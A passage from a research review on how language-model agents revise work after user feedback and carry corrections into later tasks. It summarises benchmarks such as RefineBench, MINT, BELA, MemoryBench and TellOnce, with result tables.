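| AdvancedIF | 200 | −0.5 points |
| HumanEval Pro | 800 | +0.5 points |
| MBPP Pro | 800 | +1.8 points |

The clear losses on three benchmarks probably occurred because those tasks require long texts that satisfy many conditions at once. A model that can see its last draft can change one paragraph and copy the rest. With only a summary, it has to write the text again and may lose sentences that had met other requirements. A short program is easier to rewrite from scratch, and the tests check what it does rather than how it is written. AdvancedIF may not fit this explanation, since it also grades text. But the models there had ten attempts, and most reached nearly 100%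 within five when they had the full history, so using a summary instead was unlikely to lower their final scores much.

Reflexion can also replace the old attempt with a short reflection, but Shinn and colleagues tested it mainly on tasks with little finished text to preserve. An agent that revises reports or medical advice might lose more from discarding its draft than it gains from the reflection. Keeping the latest draft with the reflection could avoid this, and Reflexion's code for quiz questions has that option.

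This evidence is still indirect, because Yen and colleagues didn't test reflections. A summary describes what happened, while a reflection also proposes what to do next. The HealthBench figure comes from only two models and 60 tasks. The results also don't show that a full history is always better, since failed attempts can encourage repetition, as they may have done with Qwen.

### When the feedback names what is missing

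The resistance reported in *Feedback Friction* seems hard to reconcile with the results in *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). *RefineBench* tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including university essay questions from South Korea, law questions from the California bar exam, and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4.1 checks every answer against it. A model has five turns, including its first answer.

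In guided refinement, Lee and colleagues tell the model after each turn which checklist items it missed. Claude Opus 4.1 started at 18.7% and reached 98.4% by the fifth turn. Most commercial models and most open models with at least 70 billion parameters ended above 90%. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points.

When the models received no feedback and had to find the problems themselves, they hardly improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and ended at 31.3%, GPT-5 ended at 29.1%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. Lee and colleagues also tried revealing only some of the missed items, leaving the model to infer the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when more of the missed items were revealed, and the researchers conclude that its main difficulty was working out what to change.

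The content of the feedback explains the contrast with *Feedback Friction* better than the use of newer models does. Lee and colleagues wrote most of the *RefineBench* checklists from a reference answer, so a missed item can contain part of that answer, and the model only has to add it. Jiang and colleagues masked the answer, so a model that learned which step of an AIME problem was wrong still had to redo the mathematics. Newer models can't be the main reason for the contrast, because *RefineBench* also includes large open models older than any that Jiang and colleagues tested.

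*RefineBench* also differs from AIME in its scoring. It uses the same checklist for feedback and grading, so a model gets full marks if it fixes every missed item and still satisfies the rest. An AIME answer is a single number, with no separate parts to fix.

The results of Yen and colleagues fit this explanation. The models ended between 93% and 100% on AdvancedIF, where the feedback listed the verdict on each requirement, and between 27% and 50% on the specialist knowledge tasks, where a critic put the rubric into its own words. The tasks also differ, which could account for some of the gap.

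Some user requests, such as "Add a bike shed", point out something missing and contain everything the model needs to fix it. The evidence suggests that a capable model will usually comply with these. If the user instead says "Your estimate of the building's load is wrong", the model still has to do the engineering, and its revision may be wrong even if the remark is accurate.

The five models in *Feedback Friction* date from late 2024 and early 2025, and the best model in *RefineBench* dates from mid-2025. Yen and colleagues tested newer ones, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro. All of these models are older than the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In the Seq@K study, the weaker models were the ones that tended to resubmit identical code, so the newest models probably do so rarely. They may still break one requirement while fixing another,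 since GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.7 both did this on the podcast task, although Opus eventually passed.

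## Simulated users who comment on successive drafts

The feedback writers in the previous group of experiments mostly acted as tutors, helping the model reach a known answer. A simulated user instead plays the person who asked for the work and reacts to each draft. The language model playing the user needs private information, such as a rubric, the right answer or the full version of a vague request, and instructions on how much to reveal at a time.

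In the bike-shed example, the private information could be a list of everything the diagram should show. A grading model would check each draft against the list, the software would pick a missing item, and the simulated user would turn it into a remark such as "Where do people leave their bikes?" The agent would then revise the diagram, and the cycle would repeat.

Each step can go wrong. If the grading model overlooks the shed, the simulated user will ask for something that is already there. A remark can also reveal more than a real user would, or leave out the point it should raise. Researchers can catch such errors by reading a sample of the conversations. But even a simulated user that makes no errors can be unlike a person. It never loses patience or asks for incompatible things, and its comments usually come from the list that determines the final score. Real users will probably be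 harder to satisfy, although a person might also accept a draft that fails several items on a list.

### MINT

MINT, a benchmark by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), is an early example in which GPT-4 plays the user. It has 586 problems from eight existing benchmarks, including ALFWorld, HotpotQA and HumanEval. On each turn, the model either uses a tool, usually by running Python code, or proposes a solution. It gets at most five turns and two proposals. In the basic condition, the user says only "Your answer is wrong", after a failed first proposal. In the other condition, GPT-4 also comments after every turn. Both conditions have the same limits, so extra tries can't explain a difference in results.

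Across 20 models, each extra step with tools raised the success rate by about 1 to 8 percentage points. These figures come from fitting a straight line, but the gains often came early. The base version of Llama 2 70B, for example, solved 2% of the problems with one step, 19% with two and 26% with five.

GPT-4's comments added between 2 and 17 points. This is the total difference over five steps, although the paper's abstract can be read as giving it as a gain per turn. GPT-3.5 gained 15 points from GPT-4's comments and lost 10 when it wrote the comments itself. GPT-4 solved 69% of the problems without comments and gained nothing from its own. So GPT-4's comments probably helped the weaker models by giving them parts of solutions they couldn't find themselves.

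Wang and colleagues also concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, generally hurt performance over several turns. Llama 2 70B solved 26% of the problems before RLHF and 18% after. Almost all of the loss came from the household tasks in ALFWorld, where its score fell from 59% to 22%. It did slightly better on reasoning problems after RLHF. GPT-4's comments raised its score by about 9 points with or without RLHF, but the two smaller versions of Llama 2 gained 3 points less from comments after RLHF. Wang and colleagues add that Llama 2's RLHF used only single-turn examples, so the result may not apply to models trained differently.

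They also compared their simulated user, GPT-4, with people. Annotators found GPT-4's comments more helpful than human-written ones in 55% of cases and less helpful in 9%. GPT-3.5 solved about a third of the problems with either kind of comment. But the human comments came from annotators who spent an average of 96 seconds on each one and had no stake in the result. The comparison shows that GPT-4 could replace people hired to give feedback, which is easier than imitating a user.

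### Earlier fixes that disappear

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. Users often want changes, and revising a long report can lose a lot of content. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five such agents, including ones from OpenAI and Perplexity, on 266 questions. Each question has a rubric, averaging 13 to 26 criteria depending on the dataset.

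Their simulated user works much like the one that had a list for the diagram. GPT-4.1-mini grades each criterion as absent from the report, partly covered or fully covered. The software picks a criterion that isn't fully covered, and GPT-4.1-mini writes a request based on the grader's explanation. In another condition, the user asks for a change of format, and in a third, the user just tells the agent to reflect on the report and revise it. Two of the researchers read 100 of the comments and judged nearly all natural, specific to the draft and possible to act on.

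The agents satisfied more than 90% of the requests, but they also broke an average of 31% of the criteria that the earlier draft had covered at least in part. Even after a request about format, which required no change of content, they broke 21%. As a result, four of the five agents covered less of the rubric after the user pointed out a gap than they had before.

The break rates overstate the net loss of coverage. Coverage fell by at most 11.5 points after a request about content and 16.2 points after one about format, presumably because the new reports also covered some criteria by chance and because a fall from full to partial coverage counts as a break. Two independent reports on the same question would also differ, but none of the conditions measured by how much. Some of the breakage may be ordinary variation between reports, though it is still a problem for a user who asked for a small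 change.

Chen and colleagues then ran up to four turns on 75 of the questions, with one new request after each draft. They compared the agents with an ideal reviser that satisfies every request and breaks nothing. By turn 4, OpenAI's agent trailed it by 9% and Perplexity's by 26%, with the others in between, and the gaps were not narrowing.

The agents also undid their own fixes. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of the requests at turn 2, but by turn 4 its reports satisfied only 66% of all the requests so far. If it still met about 90% of the latest requests, its reports satisfied only a little over half of those from the two earlier rounds. The earlier comments were still in the prompt, so a limit on recent context didn't cause the losses.

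Users can reduce the damage by raising several points at once. When a comment covered more of the unmet criteria, the agents still handled most of them and broke less of the rest. Chen and colleagues also reduced the damage by having Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model with a search tool, revise the reports of two agents. The break rate fell from 30% to 11% for OpenAI's reports and from 26% to 10% for those of DR Tulu, an open agent, though the citations in both sets still got worse. The lower break rates suggest that much of the damage comes from how the research agents work rather than from the difficulty of the edits.

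### Feedback on the research instead of the report

A user may know that a report is thin without being able to name the missing facts. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a reader who comments on how the agent did its research. GPT-4.1 plays the reader. It looks for patterns in the criteria a report met and missed, then suggests two or three areas to investigate further and the kinds of evidence to seek. It is instructed not to repeat the criteria.

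Sabharwal and colleagues ran three models in the same research agent on 50 tasks. After the first report, each model revised it either with this feedback or with a fixed request to reflect. The models with feedback then got another round. In each cell below, the figures are the incorporation rate, the regression rate and the change in score from the previous report, in points:

| Model | Self-reflection, turn 2 | Process feedback, turn 2 | Process feedback, turn 3 |
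|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15%, 13%, +2.4 | 35%, 15%, +15.4 | 27%, 19%, +1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16%, 15%, +0.1 | 37%, 17%, +11.4 | 27%, 24%, −5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26%, 16%, −0.5 | 40%, 13%, +8.2 | 32%, 9%, +4.0 |

These incorporation rates are not comparable with the 90% in the January study because they cover every criterion the previous report missed, whether or not the feedback addressed it.

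In the self-reflection runs, another round of research achieved little by itself. All three models did more research than they had for the first report, but two of them gained and lost criteria at similar rates. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, newly met 199 criteria and stopped meeting 198. The gains at turn 2 must therefore come from the content of the feedback. As in the Seq@K study, the feedback's author could see the grading results, which a real reader can't.

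In one task, the agent had to write about deepfake detection. The simulated user asked for specific detection systems, primary legal texts, and figures on how detectors perform outside benchmarks. The agent found much of this but dropped a statistic on harm to women, and its score rose from 50 to 79. In another task, the user told the agent to base a financial analysis on quarterly filings. The agent couldn't find one of the figures, so the calculations that depended on it failed. It also got some numbers wrong that had been right before, and its score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

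The third turn helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made almost no difference to GPT-4.1-mini and hurt GPT-4.1. The same break-even condition as in self-correction explains these results. GPT-4.1 had met about 62% of the criteria after turn 2, so it needed a ratio of incorporation to regression above 1.6 to improve, but its ratio was only 1.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed 2.5 and reached 3.5. GPT-4.1-mini was almost exactly at break-even.

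Sabharwal and colleagues attribute the regressions to the agent's design, because it plans, searches and writes the whole report again for every revision. At turn 3, GPT-4.1 reused only 27% of its previous citations and 2% of its five-word sequences, so it had to meet nearly every criterion from scratch. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reused 54% of its citations and 27% of its five-word sequences, and regressed far less. This is only a correlation across three models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also searched much more, but it fits the January result that a separate reviser causes fewer regressions.

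They also suggest that a third turn mainly helps weak reports. For GPT-4.1, the reports that improved in turn 3 had averaged 45 after turn 2, and those that didn't had averaged 66. Chance would produce a similar pattern, because a report that scored well by luck is likely to score worse when the agent rewrites it.

### Editing the draft instead of commenting on it

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the user corrects the draft directly, which avoids a full rewrite. The user changes the faulty passage in the model's answer and deletes whatever depends on it, and the model continues writing from that point. This removes both the mistake and the discussion of it from the context and leaves everything before the edit unchanged.

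The researchers compared this with ordinary comments over up to ten rounds, mostly on small models. In one test, the model uses a list of clues to fill in a grid showing, for example, who lives in which house. A program finds the wrong cells and gives the correct values for up to four of them, such as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". The model still has to work out what these corrections imply for the rest of the grid.

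Let $C_t$ be the cells that are right in answer $t$, $W_t$ the cells that are wrong, and $F_t$ the wrong cells that the feedback corrects. Choi and colleagues define three measures:

$$\text{CPR}=\frac{|C_t\cap C_{t+1}|}{|C_t|},\qquad \text{FAR}=\frac{|F_t\cap C_{t+1}|}{|F_t|},\qquad \text{CTRR}=\frac{|(W_t\setminus F_t)\cap C_{t+1}|}{|W_t\setminus F_t|}.$$

The correctness-preserving ratio (CPR) is the share of correct cells that stay correct, or one minus the regression rate. The feedback acceptance ratio (FAR) measures how often the model incorporates feedback. The correction through reasoning ratio (CTRR) is the share of wrong cells unmentioned in the feedback that the model also fixes.

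With ordinary comments, CPR stayed above 90% and rose over the dialogue for two of the three models. FAR fell, most sharply between turns 5 and 9, and CTRR eventually dropped below 10%. The models kept correct content but adopted fewer corrections as the dialogue went on, even though each correction included the answer.

Part of this decline may arise because solved puzzles have no wrong cells and so stop counting towards FAR and CTRR, which gives harder puzzles more weight in later turns. To isolate the effect of the long dialogue, Choi and colleagues regenerated each answer with only the puzzle, the last answer and the last comment in the prompt. The full history made models better at keeping correct cells, but it made two of the three worse at fixing cells that the feedback hadn't mentioned. Its effect on FAR varied by model, so the history alone doesn't explain why the models took up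 fewer corrections.

The research agents redid their research and lost good material, whereas these models seem to have copied too much of their last answer. A model with recent context can make either mistake, and it has to know which parts to copy to revise well.

Editing worked better than commenting on all five of the benchmarks. For two of these, Choi and colleagues also tried sending the edited draft as a new message, with the full dialogue still in the prompt. These are the shares of problems solved by the last round:

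| Model and test | First answer | Comments | Edited draft in a message | Editing in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, hard maths | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, hard maths | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

On GPQA, most of the advantage came from simply having the corrected text, and continuing from it added less. In these experiments, the much stronger GPT-5-mini wrote the comments and made the edits, so in the editing conditions it did some of the revising that the small model otherwise had to do alone. Only 41% of its edits to Gemma's maths answers were appropriate. The rest mostly repaired the error incompletely or left in text that depended on it, so a careful person might get more out of the method.

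Choi and colleagues had 15 people refine summaries of scientific papers they knew, both by editing the text and by commenting on it. On all five questions, participants on average rated editing above commenting, with the largest difference in how tired they felt. They complained that after a comment, the model changed parts they hadn't mentioned and undid edits they had already accepted, much as the research agents did. They liked a mixture of both methods best, and several described using comments to restructure the text and edits to polish it. Some found editing hard when they didn't know what the text should say.

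### Instructions that arrive bit by bit

The well-known result on long conversations in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) concerns a different problem. Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, the user first asks for the large stores in a database, then explains that size means the number of products, and then that a large store has more products than average. They released their first results in May 2025.

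Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when the model got the instruction in pieces over a conversation than when it got the complete instruction at once. GPT-4.1 went from 93% to 46% on database queries. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces wasn't to blame. The scoring favoured the long conversations, since the model could answer several times and only its best answer counted.

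Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and found that the 90th percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, guess missing details, and then build on those guesses even after the user had supplied the real details.

In these conversations, the model's early answers are wrong because it doesn't yet have the information it needs, and the user adds the next detail without saying whether the last answer was any good. The model could avoid the problem by asking questions or waiting, whereas an agent that receives a complaint about a finished report has to find out what is wrong and change it without damaging the rest. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how badly models use corrections.

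The two problems may share a cause, since in both the earlier answer is still in the model's context. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations in which the user adds details and others in which the user corrects initial details. Using GPT-4o, the researchers traced 70% to 90% of the final errors to earlier answers, and they trained models to rely on those answers less. In the conversations with corrections, however, the mistake was the user's, so they too differ from a complaint about the agent's work.

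Laban and colleagues recommend that users whose conversation has gone wrong start a new one with all their requirements in one message. Like Reflexion, this drops the failed transcript and keeps a short text, which contains the user's requirements instead of the model's diagnosis. Repeating all the earlier details at every turn also helped, though scores stayed below those for complete instructions.

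### Re-tests on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the gap in smaller models.

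Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separate three things a user might do: add a detail, change a detail, or switch to a related task. Their simulated user mostly speaks in templates, with openings such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". Every conversation ends with the user wanting exactly what an existing benchmark problem asks for, so the benchmark's own checker can score the final answer. Each kind of change occurs twice per conversation, or six times in total when all three are combined. These are the scores for GPT-5.5:

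| Task | All at once | Details added | Details changed | Task switched | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 76% | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Web research | 65% | 46% | 61% | 62% | 57% |
| Software repair | 86% | 80% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Changed details most resemble a user's correction, and GPT-5.5 handled them well, losing at most four points. It did slightly better on software repair, though four points there is only two of 50 tasks. Added details caused a large drop only in web research. The conversations with one kind of change had only three turns, so these results don't show that the problem in Laban and colleagues' longer conversations has gone away.

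Other 2026 models also scored lower when all three kinds of change were combined. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98% to 82% on the maths problems and from 51% to 40% in web research, but only from 86% to 84% on software repair. Three models scored 0% on software repair in these conversations. At least one of them, GPT-5.1, repeatedly ran out of tool calls, so its score is weak evidence of whether it understood the user.

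Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. It answered correctly at least 96% of the time after the user added or changed details, but only 82% of the time after the user switched tasks twice. In database-query conversations with a task switch, GPT-5.5's score rose from 65% to 75% when the simulated user restated the complete current request at every turn. It scored 80% without the earlier conversation, which suggests that leftover context can interfere even when the model has an exact statement of what the user wants.

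## Whether agents carry a user's feedback into the next task

When a user comments on a draft, the agent only has to revise that draft. To do better on the next task, it has to work out which parts of the comment still apply, because the user usually hasn't said.

The agent must also recognise later situations where the lesson applies. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) gives the example of a user who remarks, "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts," which sounds casual but sets a standing rule. Memory software usually finds old notes by comparing them with the new request, so it may miss the note about dollar signs when the user asks about another company. Corrections may also have conditions, such as "for enterprise clients", and a later correction may replace an earlier one. ExpeL, which collects rules across tasks, can compare many failed and successful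 attempts, while a user may mention a rule only once.

### A shopper who comes back

*Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces BELA, a test in which an agent serves the same customer repeatedly. GPT-4o plays the customer from a written description of a person. In each episode, the agent sees a category of real Amazon products, asks the customer questions and recommends one product. The customer comments on it, and the next episode starts with a new category. The agent's prompt contains the full record of earlier episodes, so the agent doesn't have to search for old comments.

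In one example, the agent recommends a vegan rice pilaf, and the customer replies that they usually prefer something with more whole grains. That comment could help the agent choose bread or cereal for this customer later, but it would not help the agent choose a lamp.

To score the recommendations, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how much each customer would like each product, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. An episode's regret is the gap between the best product in the category and the one the agent recommended:

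$$\text{regret} = y^* - y_r,$$

where $y^*$ is the best product's score and $y_r$ the recommended product's. For one customer with curly hair, a curl cream scored 95, a curl-defining lotion 85 and a hair-straightening cream 15. Recommending the lotion gives a regret of 10, and recommending the straightening cream gives a regret of 80. If an agent learns about its customer, its regret should fall from one episode to the next.

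It didn't decrease for any of the five models tested (GPT-4o, the Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude 4, and the Flash and Pro versions of Gemini 2.5). Each model completed 40 runs of ten episodes. All five did better than random recommendations but much worse than a version of Sonnet 4 that could read the customer's full description.

Yang and colleagues then varied the conditions for GPT-4o. Giving it the exact regret instead of a comment made no significant difference, and neither did replacing the record of earlier episodes with its own summaries. It also did no better with a returning customer than with a new customer in every episode, which is the clearest sign that it wasn't using what it had learned about the customer.

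The agents generally asked fewer questions in later episodes. Yang and colleagues call this a major deficiency, because an agent that keeps recommending the wrong products should ask more. They write that they didn't explicitly prompt the agents to do this, but the prompt in their appendix asks for "the fewest number of questions" needed to be confident, so the agents may partly have been following instructions. Asking fewer questions at the same regret could also be a form of learning, if earlier answers had made some questions unnecessary. That seems unlikely for GPT-4o, because its recommendations didn't improve with more questions within an episode either.

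It is unclear how much an agent could have learned in BELA. Comments on nine other categories may reveal much less about a customer than the full description does. To check that the task was solvable, the researchers had a person write the questions, and the agent found the best product in a category where it had consistently chosen one with a regret of 37.5. This shows that good questions work within one episode, but not that earlier episodes contain useful information.

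Yang and colleagues put together a sequence of conversations by hand as evidence of learning across episodes. For each episode, they searched for a conversation with meaningful questions and lower regret than the previous one, then kept it as context for the next episode. The regrets in the final sequence were 45, 22.5, 20, 20, 17.5, 12.5, 8.5, 6.5, 2 and 0.

In the first episode, the agent asked whether the customer wanted a solar-powered or a low-voltage product. By the sixth, it was asking about sustainability and price, and by the tenth it was confirming a preference for natural materials. So a model can gradually learn a customer's general preferences and use them in a new product category.

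The sequence doesn't show how often models learn, because selecting the conversations would have made regret fall even if the model had learned nothing. If a model picks the best product by luck in 5% of conversations, someone looking for a conversation with zero regret would find one after about 20 tries on average. To estimate how often models learn, one would have to count the conversations the researchers rejected or look at the 40 ordinary runs, which showed no improvement.

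### Storing comments for later tasks

BELA's agents had every earlier comment in their prompts, but a user's history eventually becomes too long to include in full. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tests systems that store feedback and look it up later. The benchmark combines 11 datasets, including legal, academic and creative writing tasks. It uses four fifths of the tasks to collect feedback and the rest to test whether that feedback helps on new tasks.

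A simulated user supplied the feedback. If a task had a known answer, a program scored the response and chose a matching comment from templates. For open-ended tasks, a language model received a user's background and any marking criteria, wrote a critique, and continued the conversation if the user would have. The model also predicted how satisfied the user was, and a program turned this prediction into actions such as clicking "like", "dislike" or "copy". The main experiments used only the written comments.

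The simplest memory systems saved each past conversation, or each message in it, as a document. For a new task, they retrieved the documents closest to it in wording or meaning. Three dedicated memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, processed the conversations into organised notes instead, but none consistently beat simple retrieval. They beat keyword retrieval on Locomo, a set of questions about long conversations, but their developers designed them for that kind of task.

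Ai and colleagues suggest that these systems treat feedback as a collection of facts. A note that the user lives in Leeds is useful as it stands, but a note that the user found the last summary too technical helps only if the agent can work out what to do differently.

Most systems with memory did better than the same model without it, but their memories also held source material for the tasks, so the gain didn't necessarily come from feedback. On tasks with a short prompt and a long answer, which presumably involve little source material, the model without memory did best. The simulated comments did help the model on the tasks they were about, so the same feedback can improve a revision without reliably improving the next task.

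The dedicated systems were also slow. MemoryOS usually took more than 17 seconds per case to build its memory, and Mem0 couldn't finish the tasks with the longest inputs in a reasonable time. The main results come from a small model, Qwen3-8B. The feedback came from many simulated users, so MemoryBench doesn't measure how well an agent learns about one person.

### Old mistakes in new episodes

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether agents avoid the mistakes they should have learned from, which a score on the next task doesn't show. It used 1,821 recorded episodes from six tasks, including ALFWorld and the Jericho text adventures. AI annotators and human experts marked where each episode went wrong and why. The agents had to learn from these records rather than from a user's comments.

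In each test, the agent first goes through an episode that contains one kind of failure, followed by up to nine episodes without it. The researchers then put the agent into a new episode just before the point where the same kind of failure occurred. They mainly measure the percentage of tests in which the agent avoids the failure, but they also count how often it repeats the failure from that point on.

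The table gives results for Qwen3-32B in Jericho. In the first two columns of figures, the lesson and the test come from the same recorded episode, and in the last two from different subtasks:

| Agent | Avoided, lesson one episode back | Avoided, lesson ten episodes back | Avoided, different subtask | Game score, different subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 23.3% | 8.3% | 26.7% | 23.9 |
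| Reflexion | 26.7% | 16.7% | 28.6% | 20.1 |
| Simple retrieval | 30.8% | 9.1% | 25.9% | 23.0 |
| EvoTest | 48.1% | 16.7% | 30.0% | 21.0 |
| ReMem | 37.0% | 36.4% | 40.7% | 21.8 |
| MemRL | 32.1% | 25.0% | 37.0% | 21.8 |
| AutoSkill | 25.9% | 27.3% | 46.2% | 17.6 |

Huang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons as unrelated episodes accumulate. Most of the avoidance rates did fall. But the rate also fell from 23.3% to 8.3% for ReAct, which has no memory of earlier episodes, so forgetting cannot explain its drop. The tests with ten episodes may have been harder. There were also very few of them, since every percentage reported for them matches a whole number of successes out of 11 or 12.

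Only simple retrieval and EvoTest, which also rewrites its own instructions, lost most of their advantage over ReAct. The other four methods kept or increased theirs. A growing store of notes could plausibly cause forgetting by making the right note harder to find, but these figures are weak evidence that agents in general forget.

The results for misapplied lessons come from more tests. When the lesson came from a different subtask one episode earlier, all six methods with memory scored lower in the game than ReAct, although five of them avoided the old failure more often. AutoSkill, which turns experience into reusable skills, avoided it most often and had the lowest score. When the lesson came from the same episode as the test, all six methods scored higher than ReAct.

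A reflection can be too specific to help with other tasks. In one reflection on a detective game, the agent tells itself to go north from the chief's office and not to enter the restaurant before checking the mayor's home. This could help on another try at the same subtask but is useless or misleading elsewhere. In another, the agent gives itself more general advice to read any documents it finds and examine objects that characters hand over. After ten episodes, the methods with memory scored about the same as ReAct, perhaps because more varied experience made them less rigid.

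Reflexion made little difference. With Qwen3-32B, it avoided the old failure in an average of 36.7% of tests across the six tasks, compared with 35.4% for ReAct. With GPT-4.1, it did slightly worse than ReAct on both tasks tested.

Poor reflections may be one reason. Both models could notice that an episode had gone wrong, but they correctly identified both the steps involved and the cause in fewer than 30% of the episodes. For mistakes confined to a single step, the agents avoided repeating the failure in 48.5% of tests when the model got all of this right, and in 37.3% otherwise.

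Agents avoided the failure in 34.6% of the 745 tests where the model had found the right steps, compared with 39.6% of the rest. In 363 of those 745 tests, the model also had the right diagnosis. In the other 382, it found the right steps but gave a wrong explanation of what had happened, and agents avoided the failure only about 21% of the time. Such an explanation may mislead an agent even when it concerns the right steps.

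This is a correlation, so it could also mean that the failures easiest to explain are the easiest to avoid. The researchers also tested the models' understanding in a separate quiz, so an agent's stored note may have been better or worse than its quiz answers.

### Corrections to newer agents

Later experiments are more encouraging when the user states the rule outright. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, started with one person's coding-agent conversations from about two months of daily use. They found 142 cases in which the agent's behaviour conflicted with one of the user's corrections. From these they made 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had cleaned up after itself. The task prompts didn't mention the preferences. The researchers varied what else the agent received, and these are the averages for six models:

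| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Old corrections retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the work | 70.1% |

Even with every rule in the prompt, agents broke almost half of the preferences. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it. Checking the work against each rule helped more than picking out the relevant rules, which suggests the agents' main difficulty was acting on what they had already read. The 29 checks were based on one user, so the exact percentages could easily differ for someone else.

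The researchers then built TellOnce, a system that extracts lasting rules from corrections, records when each one applies, and checks later work where it can. Simulated users corrected the agents during a set of practice tasks. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agents new tasks without any corrections. This table shows the percentage of responses that broke at least one of the user's preferences, in ClawArena, a set of agent tasks, and in travel planning:

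| Model and test | No memory | Mem0 | TellOnce's rules, as text only | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% | 93.0% | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 83.1% | 54.6% | 34.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 96.1% | 86.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2% | 47.5% | 16.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5% | 53.6% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
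| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | 37.8% | 33.8% | 18.2% | 14.5% |

In five of the six rows, most of the improvement came from turning corrections into clear rules. Following the preferences had little effect on how well the agents did the tasks.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues also tried feedback on how to solve coding problems. After learning from 60 tasks, both GPT-5.6 models scored higher on their first drafts for new tasks, but by less than two points out of 100. After further feedback within the new tasks, Sol's lead over the same model without memory grew to 5.4 points, while Luna's was only 0.6. Advice about one program often doesn't fit the next, unlike a preference such as explaining important trade-offs, which can apply unchanged to many tasks.

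Vahdat and Vaezipoor report an even larger gain for their own system. In 71 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.7, they corrected an agent while it worked on one company, then tested it on another. The agent met 55% of the corrections' requirements with simple retrieval of past conversations and 95% with their system, which rewrites corrections as direct instructions and adds each one to the prompt when it becomes relevant. With Mem0 and Zep, two systems designed to remember facts, it met only 12% to 15%.

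The 95% is probably higher than what a user would see after months of work. Each scenario started with an empty memory and added only its own corrections, so the agent had few rules to choose from. Vahdat and Vaezipoor also designed both the system and the test.

Users often don't state a preference as an explicit rule. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and other personal details, such as a pollen allergy. They asked each system about the detail directly, and separately gave it a task where the detail mattered, such as planning a spring picnic. When the user had stated the detail directly, Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled it 99.5% of the time and took it into account 71.9% of the time. When the user had only mentioned it in passing, for example in an email they wanted polished, the figures were 56.1% and 37.6%.

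On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the best use of what it remembered, but it acted on only about two thirds of the details it could recall. The scoring may be slightly harsh, because a response passed only if it reflected the detail better than the same model's response without memory. For example, a model that would have suggested an indoor picnic anyway got no credit for remembering the allergy.

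The 2025 findings therefore hold only in part. General-purpose memory systems still do little to make agents follow corrections, as they did in MemoryBench, and on Vahdat and Vaezipoor's test they did worse than simple retrieval. But agents now carry clearly stated corrections into new tasks fairly well if software turns them into rules and checks the work. None of these 2026 experiments repeats BELA's harder test of inferring a person's tastes from comments on unrelated products. They also don't include the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those would improve from one episode to the next.

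### What developers report

Developers have added memory across conversations to their products. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a background process that reviews a user's past ChatGPT conversations and keeps a summary up to date. For example, after a user's planned trip to Singapore, the process updates its note to record that they went. An earlier version of ChatGPT's memory mostly saved what users asked it to remember, and those notes became outdated.

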